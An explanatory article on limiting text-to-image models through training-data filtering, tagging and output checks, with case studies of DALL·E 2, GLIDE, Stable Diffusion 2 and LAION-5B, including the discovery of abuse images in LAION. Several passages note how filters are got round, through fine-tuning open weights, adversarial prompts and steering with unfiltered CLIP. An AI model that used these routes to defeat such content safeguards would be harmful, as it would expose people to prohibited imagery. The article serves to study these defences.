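# Keeping text-to-image and other non-language AI models within their intended domain: training-set filtering, tagging and output restriction

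## How a text-to-image model works and what it means to bound it

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that generates a picture from a written prompt. Developers train these models on large collections of captioned images, and people use them to illustrate, design and edit. A model's intended domain is the set of outputs and uses its developer has in mind. An out-of-scope generation is any output outside that domain, such as a picture of something the developer forbids or one that performs a task the model wasn't built for. Chatbot developers face a similar problem, but they work with text for both requests and answers. A text-to-image model turns text into a grid of coloured pixels, so a limit has to hold across two different kinds of data.

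### From a prompt to a picture

Many of today's text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image remains. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) divides such a model into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. A denoising network uses those numbers to turn noise into an image. An autoencoder translates between pixels and a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, in which the denoising takes place. Denoising the latent takes less computation than denoising pixels. Before Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the denoising out of pixel space in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, training a strong diffusion model often took hundreds of GPU days, and much of that computation went into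 detail that the eye barely registers.

Suppose a user types "a red bicycle leaning against a bakery window" into Lens, a fairly small model (3.8 billion parameters) that the Microsoft Lens Team presented in *Lens* (2026). An optional rewriting module, itself a language model, may first expand the sentence into a fuller description. The text encoder is GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter language model. It is not used to generate text here; the system takes the numbers from four of its internal layers as the encoded prompt. A random number generator then fills a latent with noise. The denoising network receives the noisy latent and the encoded prompt, and estimates how to change the latent so that it looks less like noise and more like an image that fits the prompt. The system takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process, for 20 steps by default. Finally, the decoder half of the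 autoencoder expands the latent into a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The whole process takes about three seconds on one high-end graphics processor. The same prompt with different starting noise produces a different bicycle and bakery.

Most earlier denoising networks were U-Nets, built from layers that process neighbouring pixels together, but developers have since moved to transformers, the architecture behind language models, as Feng et al. recount in *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026). Other systems generate an image without diffusion, as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates a sentence.

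The developers of Lens trained only the denoising network on their image collection. They used an existing text encoder and autoencoder and kept both frozen, which Creţu and colleagues describe as the standard approach, since training all three blocks from scratch is expensive. Filtering the image collection therefore changes only what the denoising network learns from, and doesn't remove anything the text encoder learned from its own training data.

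### What the model learns from its data

Training uses image-caption pairs. For Lens there were about 800 million, with captions that another model wrote at an average length of 109 words. A current training recipe is flow matching, which *NanoFLUX* (2026) sets out compactly. Take a training image and compress it to a latent *x*₀. Draw random noise *ε* of the same size, pick a number *t* between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

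*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *x*₀ + *t ε*

At *t* = 0 this is the clean image and at *t* = 1 it is pure noise. The network *f* receives the mixture *x*ₜ, the number *t* and the caption *p*, and has to predict *ε* − *x*₀, the direction that leads from the image to the noise. The training procedure adjusts the network to make the average squared error small:

average of ‖ *f*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *p*) − (*ε* − *x*₀) ‖²

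To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards. Older diffusion models mix image and noise on a different schedule, and many predict the noise itself. According to Feng et al., these are the main differences between the two kinds of model.

The formula explains why a model reproduces what its data contains. The prediction that minimizes squared error is an average over all the training images that could have produced this noisy mixture under this caption. The formula has no term for penalizing unwanted images, so the training images are the only standard for a good output. If a tenth of the pictures captioned "street market" show someone smoking, a well-fitted model will put smokers into roughly a tenth of its street markets, unprompted. Rombach and colleagues describe diffusion models as "designed to learn a data distribution", which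 includes the proportions of different kinds of images. Real models match these proportions only approximately, but Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, give this property as their reason to expect that the share of unsafe images in a training set matters more than their number.

### A rule in words, a result in pixels

A developer writes a rule in words, such as "no graphic violence". People cannot check 800 million training images, or every picture a service produces, against that rule, so developers use an image classifier, a second model that takes a picture and returns a label or a score. The classifier makes mistakes, and its training also determines, usually without anyone discussing it, whether a photograph of surgery or a painting of a martyrdom counts as graphic violence.

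Checking the prompt takes less computation than checking the image, but the prompt doesn't fully determine the image. Creţu and colleagues write generation as *x* = *M*(*p*, *z*), where *M* is the model, *p* the prompt and *z* the initial noise. A prompt check examines only *p*, while the model uses what it learned from its training data to fill in everything the prompt leaves open. A harmless prompt can therefore produce a forbidden image. Friedrich and colleagues found that about 1% of the images their models made from safe prompts counted as unsafe, though some of these may be classifier errors. A prompt check can also flag harmless requests. For example, a prompt containing "knife" and "blood orange" is most likely meant to produce a picture of food.

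A model that handles text and images in a single network may not carry a rule from one to the other. In *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-5 drew nine well-known film posters from memory and, separately, described them in writing. The descriptions failed 45% of the points on the grading list and the drawings about 6%. Nine posters is a small sample, but two smaller models that the researchers trained on invented faces behaved similarly. They drew the right face for a name but answered questions about its hair or eye colour at little better than chance. A model's ability to draw something is thus to some extent separate from its ability to describe it. The paper also shows that a model with safety training on text alone could still generate unsafe images when the request used an unfamiliar expression for the forbidden thing.

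A plain image generator also cannot refuse a request. A chatbot can decline a bad request and explain why, but the denoising loop produces a picture whatever the prompt, so a refusal has to come from another component. In the service that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes, a language model checks each request before the image model receives it. Developers can also build image generation into the chat model, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports, which lets the chat model itself decline.

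### Content and function

Developers can bound a text-to-image model's content or its function, and the two call for different tools. Content bounds limit what a picture may depict, ruling out things such as nudity, real people's faces or company logos. Developers can also bound function, meaning what people may use the model to do. For example, a developer might intend a model for illustration and not want to offer it as a tool for solving chemistry problems.

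A picture can satisfy the first kind of bound and violate the second. For example, a picture of a whiteboard covered in handwriting is unobjectionable as content, but if the handwriting correctly solves a problem the user typed in, the image model has worked as a problem solver. OpenAI tested for this by having an image model write its reasoning and an answer inside a picture, then grading the answer.

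Most content bounds can be checked by looking at the picture alone, but a bound on function often depends on what the picture accomplishes for the person who asked for it. This makes a bound on function hard to enforce by filtering training images. For example, it is not obvious which photographs one would have to delete to stop a model from doing arithmetic on a painted blackboard.

### Three places to set a limit

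The earliest place to bound a model is the training set. Training-set filtering removes items before training so that the model does not learn from them. Nearly every developer filters for quality, and the Lens pipeline is typical. Only one of its nine cleaning steps, which removes sexual or otherwise unsafe images, concerns the model's intended domain. The other eight deal with problems such as broken files, watermarks, blur and near-duplicates. Creţu and colleagues point out that quality filtering cannot prevent a model from generating a particular thing.

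A developer can also keep an item and tag it with a label, such as a content rating, a quality score or the size of the original image. The tag can then serve as conditioning, an extra input that the network receives during training and learns to match in its output, as it does with the caption. At generation time, a user or a service sets the tag to the desired value. The model still learns from the restricted material, and the tag steers its output towards or away from it.

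Output restriction acts when the model is in use. It covers checks on the prompt, steering during the denoising steps, and checks on the finished picture. It leaves the model's parameters as they were. (Some researchers go further and retrain a finished model to suppress a concept, a technique they call concept erasure.)

How effective each of these methods is depends on who holds the parameters. With a closed-weight model, users send requests to the developer's service, and every request passes through the developer's checks. Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an open-weight model, so they can leave out the checks and set the tags however they like. Filtering still affects a downloaded model, because the model was never trained on the deleted images. But whoever downloads it can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller dataset, and that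 dataset may contain exactly what the developer removed. Creţu and colleagues report that this usually takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, so the distinction between open and closed models is not sharp.

### Concepts, filters and their errors

Creţu and colleagues define a concept as a yes/no property of an image, such as "contains a dog". Let *D* be the training dataset and *D*c the part of it whose images show concept *c*. Filtering *c* then means training on *D* \ *D*c, the dataset without those items. The same researchers found no agreed definition of data filtering in policy documents or the technical literature. Some writers use the term for removing the unwanted thing itself, while others use it for removing one ingredient of it.

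The definition assumes that someone knows the correct label for each image. In practice, a classifier guesses the label, and two numbers describe how good its guesses are. In a hypothetical example, a developer wants a model that cannot draw dogs and filters a collection of 1,000 images, 100 of which contain a dog. The filter flags 90 of the dog images, but it also flags 45 of the other 900, mostly images of wolves.

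Recall is the share of unwanted items that a filter catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Even at that rate, a third of the 135 images the filter deleted were acceptable, and 10 dogs remain among the 865 surviving images. At the same rates, a collection of a billion images would lose 45 million acceptable pictures and keep 10 million pictures of dogs. A stricter setting of the same classifier would remove more of the dogs but also more of the wolves.

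### Composition

Even a filter with perfect recall can fail, because a model can draw things that were not in its training set. If the set has many photographs of hedgehogs and many of stained glass, but none of a hedgehog made of stained glass, a good text-to-image model will probably still draw one when prompted. It learned what "hedgehog" contributes to an image from one group of captions and what "stained glass" contributes from another, and the prompt includes both. Combining concepts learned from separate training items in one new output is called composition.

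Such examples are hard to verify because few developers disclose their training data. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, tested some on a model trained on a known set of 50 million Flickr images. The model produced plausible pictures of a cow jumping over a candlestick, and a search of the training captions found nothing similar. Captions can omit things, though they would probably mention a leaping cow. The training data did include "a cat eating sushi", a stock example of novelty, in a photograph of a restaurant mural.

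Composition does not always work. In another of Bradley's experiments, models trained on simple rendered scenes of one to three objects had to place more than three at given positions. One model placed up to seven. Another, which had the same architecture and training images and differed only in how the positions were encoded, never reliably placed more than three. A developer could hardly predict from the dataset which model would result, so it would be rash to rely on a model being unable to combine what it has learned.

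Suppose a developer allows hedgehogs and stained glass but forbids glass hedgehogs. If the training set has no pictures of glass hedgehogs, filtering them out achieves nothing. The developer has to remove all the hedgehogs or all the stained glass, and Creţu and colleagues apply this reasoning to a forbidden category that combines two separately common concepts. Either choice also removes harmless pictures, so a model trained without hedgehogs will struggle to draw one on a lawn.

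## DALL·E 2: removing violent and sexual images before training

OpenAI opened its text-to-image model DALL·E 2 to a limited group of users in April 2022. In June, it published an account of how it had prepared the training data, a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. The company did not want the model to depict graphic violence or sexual content. It expected a model trained on the unfiltered collection to produce such pictures on request, and perhaps also in response to innocuous prompts. It therefore removed violent and sexual images before training, and much of the account concerns the side effects of removing them.

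### How OpenAI built the filters

OpenAI trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images in DALL·E 2's training data. It reused the approach that Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) had taken with GLIDE, the company's previous text-to-image model.

The work began with a specification of which images should get each category's label. The team then gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples per category. These were very few for a classifier that had to classify images from across the internet, so the team used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the images that people label next. The team then retrained the classifier on the larger set and repeated the process.

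One active-learning loop reduced false positives. The team set the classifier's threshold so that it flagged nearly every violent or sexual image, along with many harmless ones, and people labelled the flagged images. If the classifier had mistaken a plate of spaghetti for a wound, for example, the label "not violent" would make the next version less likely to repeat the mistake. Because most of the flagged images were harmless, the labellers also saw fewer disturbing pictures. The loop did not help find violent or sexual images that the classifier missed, because nobody examined the unflagged images.

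To find harmful images that the classifier missed, the team ran a second loop. It trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each time holding back a different part of the labelled set, and noted which of the held-back positives the classifier tended to call harmless. It then searched the unlabelled collection for these images' nearest neighbours, the pictures a neural network rated most similar to them, and people labelled the results. If the classifier often missed fights photographed in poor light, the search would bring up more dim photographs, some of them violent. With many processors working in parallel, the active-learning step took minutes rather than hours or days. Because the search starts from known positives, it is unlikely to find a kind of violent picture that resembles nothing in the labelled set.

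Finally, OpenAI ran the classifiers over the entire dataset with a threshold that favoured recall, accepting the loss of many good images to remove nearly all the bad ones. It reasoned that it could fine-tune the model later to teach it something new, but that removing something the model had already learned would be much harder. This is a good argument for a developer that keeps the model on its own servers, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2, but a weaker one for an open-weight model, which anyone can fine-tune.

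The filters removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy, so the violations that the filters caught made up less than 2.5% of the dataset. OpenAI hoped that better classifiers would let it reclaim some of the acceptable images. It did not publish a recall figure for the finished filters.

### What changed in the model

To see what the filters did, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. When asked for explicit or graphic content, the filtered model generally produced less of it. OpenAI gave no rates, so the test shows the direction of the effect but not its size. (Friedrich and colleagues later measured the effect, and the cost in image quality, in a controlled experiment.)

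The filtered model also lost some content that OpenAI had not set out to remove. Bouchard (2022), in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2*, reproduces OpenAI's caption for images generated from the prompt "military protest", which notes that the filtered model almost never drew guns. A classifier that has learned to recognize violence may well also flag weapons in images that aren't graphically violent, such as a picture of a soldier carrying a rifle.

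OpenAI paid more attention to the prompt "a ceo". The unfiltered model drew more men than women, which OpenAI attributed mostly to its training data, but the filtered model drew almost only men. The company had already acknowledged the general problem during the preview. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) recounts that OpenAI filtered out sexual content partly because such content could disproportionately harm women, then found that the model drew fewer women in general.

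OpenAI suggested two reasons the filter removed more images of women. Even if the original dataset contained about as many women as men, it may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often. The team may also have introduced bias through how it defined the categories or built the classifiers. A better classifier would help only with the second cause, because even a perfect filter will remove more images of women if the dataset sexualizes women more than men.

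OpenAI measured the effect by counting words such as "parent", "woman" and "kid" in the images' captions before and after filtering, which took a few minutes on its computing cluster. The filters, which judged only the images, had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%. Word counts are a rough measure because captions don't always mention the people in a picture, but they agreed with what the team had seen in the generated images.

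### Reweighting the images that remained

OpenAI made some of the remaining images count for more during training, because it did not want to put the deleted images back. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, leaving two cats for every dog, so a model trained on the result will draw too many cats. Multiplying the training loss of every dog image by 2 corrects this, because it has the same effect as showing the model each dog twice.

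The real dataset did not come sorted into cats and dogs, and OpenAI wanted a method that would not require anyone to list the affected groups by hand. It trained another classifier, whose task was to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers drawn from each. Write *p*₀(*x*) for how common images like *x* are in the unfiltered dataset, and *p*₁(*x*) for how common they are in the filtered one. For a well-trained classifier,

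P(unfiltered | *x*) = *p*₀(*x*) / (*p*₀(*x*) + *p*₁(*x*))

P(filtered | *x*) = *p*₁(*x*) / (*p*₀(*x*) + *p*₁(*x*))

Dividing the first by the second gives the weight:

*w*(*x*) = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*) = *p*₀(*x*) / *p*₁(*x*)

Images like *x* make up a share *p*₁(*x*) of the filtered data. Multiplying their loss by *w*(*x*) during training makes them count as *p*₁(*x*) × *p*₀(*x*) / *p*₁(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*), their original share. In OpenAI's example, the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of being from the unfiltered set and therefore a 0.2 probability of being from the filtered set, so its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Such an image is four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so it should count four times.

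The same formula works for the cats and dogs. Suppose there are 1,000 of each at the start:

| | Before the filter | After the filter | P(unfiltered \| image) | Weight | Count after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1,000 | 500 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 375 |
| Dogs | 1,000 | 250 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 375 |

Each dog counts twice as much as each cat, as in the simple version.

The method works only if the classifier isn't too good. A perfect classifier would learn exactly which images the filter deletes, so all the remaining images would get the same weight. If the filter deletes 5% of the data, each remaining image's share of the dataset grows by the same factor, so every weight would be 0.95 and the reweighting would change nothing. The classifier has to detect that pictures of women have become rarer without learning which of them the filter removed. OpenAI therefore chose a weak classifier.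 It took a small version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and trained only a linear probe, a single simple layer applied to CLIP's representation of an image.

OpenAI then fine-tuned its filtered model with the new weights. On the biased examples that the team had found earlier, the model now behaved much more like the unfiltered one. The team also repeated the word count, weighting each caption by its image's weight, and the change caused by filtering shrank for most of the words it checked. OpenAI gives the new reductions for "man" and "woman" as 1% and −1%, but the same sentence swaps the two earlier figures, so the new ones may be swapped too. If so, "woman" was now 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "man" 1% more frequent, which is also the reading in The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*. Either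 way, the gap between the two words fell from eight percentage points to two.

This reweighting was meant only to move the model back towards the unfiltered data, in which "a ceo" already meant a man more often than not. OpenAI said it was not trying to fix the biases of the original dataset. It later applied a further technique, announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, to make the people in the model's pictures more diverse. Reweighting also depends on enough relevant images remaining after filtering. If a filter has deleted nearly every picture of an armed soldier, a large weight on the few that remain will mostly teach the model to draw those few.

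### Deleting near-duplicates

OpenAI wanted DALL·E 2 to produce original pictures, but earlier internal models had sometimes reproduced training images exactly. To measure how often this happened, the team generated pictures for 50,000 prompts taken from the training captions and compared each one with the training image for that caption. A few hundred, less than 1%, were true copies. Almost all were simple vector graphics, and every copied image had near-duplicates in the training set. For example, the set might contain the same clock showing one, two and three o'clock.

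To fix this, the team kept only one image from each group of near-duplicates. Checking every pair of images would have required hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so they first sorted the images into clusters of similar ones and searched only within each cluster. In a trial on part of the data, with 1,024 clusters, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs. Repeating the search with five different clusterings raised the figure to 97%.

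Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset, about five times as much as the filters for violence and sex. The team worried that this would hurt the model, since a series of clock pictures may help it learn how clocks show the time. But human judges slightly preferred pictures from a model trained on the deduplicated data to those from an otherwise identical model trained on the full dataset. A large cut therefore need not hurt the model if most of the removed data is redundant. The team ran the 50,000 prompts again and found no copied images, even when it compared each picture with the whole training set. The prompts were again training captions, so the model might still, in rare cases, copy an image in response to some other prompt.

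### GLIDE without people

OpenAI used its broadest filter before DALL·E 2, for a small version of GLIDE (300 million parameters) that it released in December 2021 for anyone to download. Nichol and colleagues worried that people would use such a model for disinformation and deepfakes (convincing fake pictures of real people). Many of these uses depend on pictures of people, so the team trained the model without any.

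For the people filter, they labelled several thousand random training images by hand. They took three overlapping or adjacent crops to cover the longer side of each image, ran them through CLIP and averaged the results. A simple classifier then used the averages to separate images with people from those without. An early version missed some people who were in low light or partly hidden, and a higher-resolution version of CLIP corrected the cases they had found. They set the threshold so that the filter would miss less than 1% of the images with people. They then ran it on 1,024 new images, checked those it had classified as having no people, and found no people in them.

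The filters left about 67 million image-text pairs out of several hundred million. A test on at most 1,024 of these images found no people, but that result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with people in about 3 of every 1,000 remaining images, or some 200,000 pictures. If there were that many, they had little effect on the model, which never produced a recognizable human when Nichol and colleagues tried a set of adversarial prompts.

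Two more filters covered violent objects and hate symbols. For violence, the team used CLIP to search the images for terms such as "weapon" and trained a classifier on the results. The same kind of search found very few hate symbols, perhaps because the sources of the data had already excluded them. The team collected examples of the swastika and the Confederate flag from a search engine and built a filter for those two symbols. They expected other hate symbols, especially ones less familiar in America, to remain in the data.

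The released model was also worse at drawing things other than people. It drew a recycling symbol or an orange triangle less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on OpenAI's internal data, although no filter had targeted either. It was also much worse at combining unusual concepts, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. Nichol and colleagues suspected that the smaller dataset explained the poorer symbols. The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss in quality came from filtering, because the two models were trained on largely separate collections of images, and the released model's collection was smaller. OpenAI also didn't quantify the loss. Standard test prompts include people so often that the model would have scored lower for doing what its developers intended.

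Removing images of people did not eliminate social bias either. The model drew more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", and its images of "a religious place" usually looked like churches.

Nichol and colleagues also tested the filtered model in a publicly available program that uses CLIP to steer the image. At each denoising step, CLIP scores how well the unfinished picture fits the prompt, and the program adjusts the picture to raise the score. This copy of CLIP had been trained on unfiltered data, and with it the filtered model produced some recognizable facial expressions and some hateful imagery. The added risk was probably small, since the same CLIP model gave results of about the same quality with another image generator that anyone could already download. But the test shows that a filter limits only the model trained on the filtered data, and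 people can combine that model with one trained on unfiltered data. The released GLIDE could also still fill in an erased part of an existing picture, including a picture of people supplied by the user.

LAION, a group that publishes open image datasets, soon fine-tuned the released model on ordinary web images and put the results online. The last round of training for its third version used about 2.5 million image-text pairs, compared with 67 million in the original training. LAION chose the prompt "People are walking with umbrellas in the rain" to show how its model differed from OpenAI's.

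### From DALL·E 3 to the current models

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added more specific ones for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. This gave OpenAI more training data and reduced the model's bias against drawing women, who had been overrepresented among the images that the sexual-content filter removed. In 2022 OpenAI had corrected for the loss of these images by reweighting the training data, but now it removed fewer of them. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity, and OpenAI relied on checks at generation time to catch it.

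It is hard to tell how much the new filters changed the balance between men and women. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that DALL·E 3 tended by default to draw people who looked white, female and young. When OpenAI tested the same model in 2025 with prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", 86% of the people in the pictures were men. The figure for its successor, the image generator built into GPT‑4o, was 79%. The results evidently depend heavily on the prompts, and none of these tests compared models that differed only in their filters. OpenAI planned to make further improvements by adding more diverse examples in post-training, the training that follows the main run.

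OpenAI also filtered all the training datasets for Sora, its first video model, removing the most explicit, violent or otherwise sensitive material, including some hate symbols. Its *Sora System Card* (2024) describes filtering before training as "an additional layer of defense" alongside other measures, and as an extension of the methods used for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3.

OpenAI's more recent accounts of training-data filtering are shorter. The March 2025 document on GPT‑4o's image generator covers refusals and checks on prompts and finished images, but not the filtering of training images. It is an addendum to the *GPT‑4o System Card*, which has a section on the model's training data. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) mentions "rigorous filtering" for data quality and risk, and safety classifiers that help to prevent the use or generation of harmful or sensitive content. The *ChatGPT Images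 2.0 System Card* (2026) does not discuss training data, but it does show that the model could still generate prohibited images. In standard mode, 22% of the images generated from adversarial prompts violated OpenAI's policies before the company's checks removed most of them.

In the September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI says it filters its training data to reduce personal information and uses safety classifiers to "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive content. Its only example is explicit material such as sexual content involving a minor. The passage on training data does not name graphic violence, one of the two categories in the 2022 account, though "harmful" may cover it. OpenAI gives no figures for how much the classifiers remove, how much they miss, or how the removal affects the rest of the model's output.

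## Stable Diffusion 2 and the LAION dataset: choosing where the filter cuts

OpenAI set the thresholds for DALL·E 2's filters privately, and outsiders saw neither the images nor their scores. In the same year, LAION published a dataset in which nearly every item had a score for how likely it was to be unsafe, so each developer could choose its own cut-off. Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion models, chose a very strict cut-off in November 2022 and a very lenient one in December. LAION withdrew the original dataset in 2023, and developers have since released many newer models, but few other developers have changed a filter's threshold so publicly.

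### A score for each link

LAION-5B came out in March 2022 with 5.85 billion image-caption pairs, 2.3 billion of them in English. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as they describe in *LAION-5B* (2022). They collected the address of each image and its alt text, the description a web page gives for people who can't see the picture. After dropping very small images and very short captions, they used CLIP to measure how well each caption fitted its picture and discarded the poor matches. This reduced about 50 billion candidates to just under 6 billion. The dataset contains addresses, captions and measurements but no pictures, so developers have to download the images from the original websites to train on it.

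LAION tried to remove illegal images but kept pornographic and otherwise offensive ones and tagged them, partly to encourage research on dataset curation. One tag, *punsafe*, is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that an image is pornographic or sexualized. A different classifier covered other disturbing content, such as violence, so a developer who filters by *punsafe* alone keeps most of the violent pictures. OpenAI had removed such pictures from the training data for DALL·E 2.

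*LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the announcement of the dataset, counted an image as unsafe if it scored above 0.5, which flagged about 3% of the collection. Beaumont noted that other thresholds would give a different balance between recall (the share of unsafe images that are flagged) and precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe). The classifier was right about 96% of the time on 3,000 hand-labelled images, half of them unsafe. That accuracy is a poor guide to how many acceptable images a filter would remove from web data, where nearly all images are harmless.

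LAION was inconsistent about how far developers could trust the scores. Beaumont wrote that the scores filtered out almost all the unsafe results in LAION's search tool, which gave confidence that models trained on the data would not be "unexpectedly unsafe". Schuhmann and colleagues warned developers not to rely on the tags to create a safe subset for commercial products, and recommended the dataset for academic research only. They also asked developers to state which subsets and tags they had used.

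### Stable Diffusion 2.0: a cut-off of 0.1

The first Stable Diffusion models learned from a broad selection of LAION's images, including some with high unsafe scores. Stability AI trained version 2.0 from scratch. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company filtered out explicit pornography with a *punsafe* cut-off of 0.1, which the card calls "conservative", and required a score of at least 4.5 from a separate model that estimates how attractive a picture is.

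A cut-off of 0.1 deletes many images that are probably harmless by the classifier's own estimate. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a cathedral a score of 0.01, a swimming race 0.15 and a pornographic picture 0.99. LAION's default cut-off of 0.5 would delete only the pornographic picture, but Stability AI's would also delete the swimming race, which has an estimated 85% chance of being harmless. Nearly all pornography shows people, so a harmless picture of a person is more likely than a picture of a cathedral to get an intermediate score. The stricter filter therefore removes a larger share of pictures of people, much as OpenAI's sexual-content filter removed a larger share of pictures of women.

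Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, explained to users on Discord that the company had to block either images of children or pornography, because allowing both would be disastrous (Fortune, 2022). The concern is that a model that can draw both may be able to combine them. Stability AI chose to remove pornography, and some users accused it of censorship.

Users also complained about pictures of ordinary, clothed people, and Stability AI largely agreed. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company wrote that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good results. It gave no count. It also said the new dataset had greatly improved pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine-learning developers, called the filter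 overly aggressive and attributed the poorer pictures of people partly to the dataset's wider focus on other subjects.

Some of what users missed was lost for reasons other than the filter. Adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a fantasy artist whose name was popular in prompts, no longer had the desired effect, and celebrities were harder to generate. Many users suspected that Stability AI had removed artists' work from the data. The Decoder reported that Mostaque denied this and attributed the change to a new text encoder. Stability AI had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed. Because version 2.0 differed from its predecessor in both its training images and its text encoder, comparing the two versions alone can't show how much the filter harmed pictures of people.

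### Stable Diffusion 2.1: a cut-off of 0.98

On December 7, 2022, Stability AI released version 2.1. The company said it had listened to its users and made the filter less aggressive to reduce false positives, while still removing adult content. Apple's copy of the model card on Hugging Face gives the new cut-off as 0.98. The smaller of the two main models trained for another 220,000 steps at this cut-off. The larger one trained for 55,000 more steps at the old cut-off of 0.1, then 155,000 at 0.98.

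At 0.98, the filter deletes only images that the classifier rates as almost certainly unsafe. It keeps an image with a score of 0.9, which means a 90% probability of being unsafe. Stability AI had therefore moved from a setting much stricter than LAION's default to one much more lenient, and its announcement doesn't mention testing anything in between. Some of the images it regained would have been false positives, such as the hypothetical swimmers, but others were probably images the filter was meant to remove.

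Stability AI reported that 2.1 drew people much better, including their anatomy and hands. Both versions used OpenCLIP, so the text encoder can't explain the improvement. But 2.1 also had more training, and the company did not publish a comparison in which only the filter changed. The release shows how quickly a developer can add back what a filter removed. Version 2.0 took 1.4 million training steps at its two basic resolutions, and producing 2.1 from it took a much shorter round of further training.

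The 2.1 model card can also mislead readers about the filter threshold. In Microsoft's copy, a general passage on training data still gives the cut-off as 0.1 and calls it conservative. Someone who read only that passage would conclude that 2.1 used the same strict filter as 2.0.

### Explicit pictures after filtering

The strict filter made sexually explicit pictures harder to generate with Stable Diffusion 2.0, as Fortune reported, but it probably did not prevent them entirely. The classifier misses some unsafe images, and the text encoder had learned from its own training data. Friedrich and colleagues later found that a model trained only on images their classifier had not flagged still produced unsafe pictures in response to adversarial prompts.

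A stricter filter on a new open-weight model doesn't affect copies of the old one, so users who wanted explicit pictures could keep using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on less strictly filtered data. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, estimated in an interview for *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) that there were probably thousands of models derived from version 1.5. Many of their makers had specialized them for explicit content.

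### Known abuse images in the dataset

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B contained links to known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts had validated 1,008. The validated links made up about one in 5.8 million of the dataset's entries.

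Thiel's team relied mainly on hash matching, which avoids the need for researchers to look at the images. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Child-protection organizations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, and a program can check pictures against those lists. An exact hash changes if the file changes at all, while a perceptual hash tolerates small changes, such as resizing. The researchers submitted image addresses to PhotoDNA, a perceptual-hashing service from Microsoft, which fetched the pictures and compared them with known material. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally examine such images. The team also compared exact hashes and used a classifier to look for abuse images that were not yet on any list.

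About 30% of the addresses the team tested no longer worked, so the check could not reconstruct everything developers had downloaded in 2022. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times what the team had found, though he called this a gut feeling.

LAION had tried to keep child abuse material out by using CLIP to compare pictures with a list of forbidden keywords. Thiel considered some of the keywords poorly chosen because they named legal categories that an image model is unlikely to recognize. He argued that LAION could have removed all the known images during collection if it had worked with a child-safety organization. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends checking future datasets against existing lists of known images.

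Developers who trained on LAION-5B could also have excluded the images. Most of the material that Thiel found had *punsafe* scores above 0.9, so a cut-off of 0.1 would have removed most of it. But a tag like this protects a model only if the developer uses it. LAION left that decision to developers, and those who built the first Stable Diffusion models kept high-scoring images.

It is harder to say how much these images contributed to what the models could generate. Thiel's team thought they probably had some influence, and Fortune (2023) reports that the team was also concerned about repeated harm to victims who appear in the dataset several times. But Thiel emphasized that the early models had learned from both pictures of children and adult sexual content, and were good at combining concepts. Removing the known abuse images would not have removed that ability. It would still have been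 necessary, because possessing or distributing the images is illegal.

### Cleaning the dataset without publishing a list

LAION withdrew its datasets on December 19, 2023, before the full report was published. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months.

If LAION had published a corrected version with only the illegal links deleted, anyone with the old dataset could have compared the two and obtained a list of those links. Thiel told Hendrix that he had been more optimistic about a simple clean-up before he recognized this problem. He concluded that the dataset needed a much larger change.

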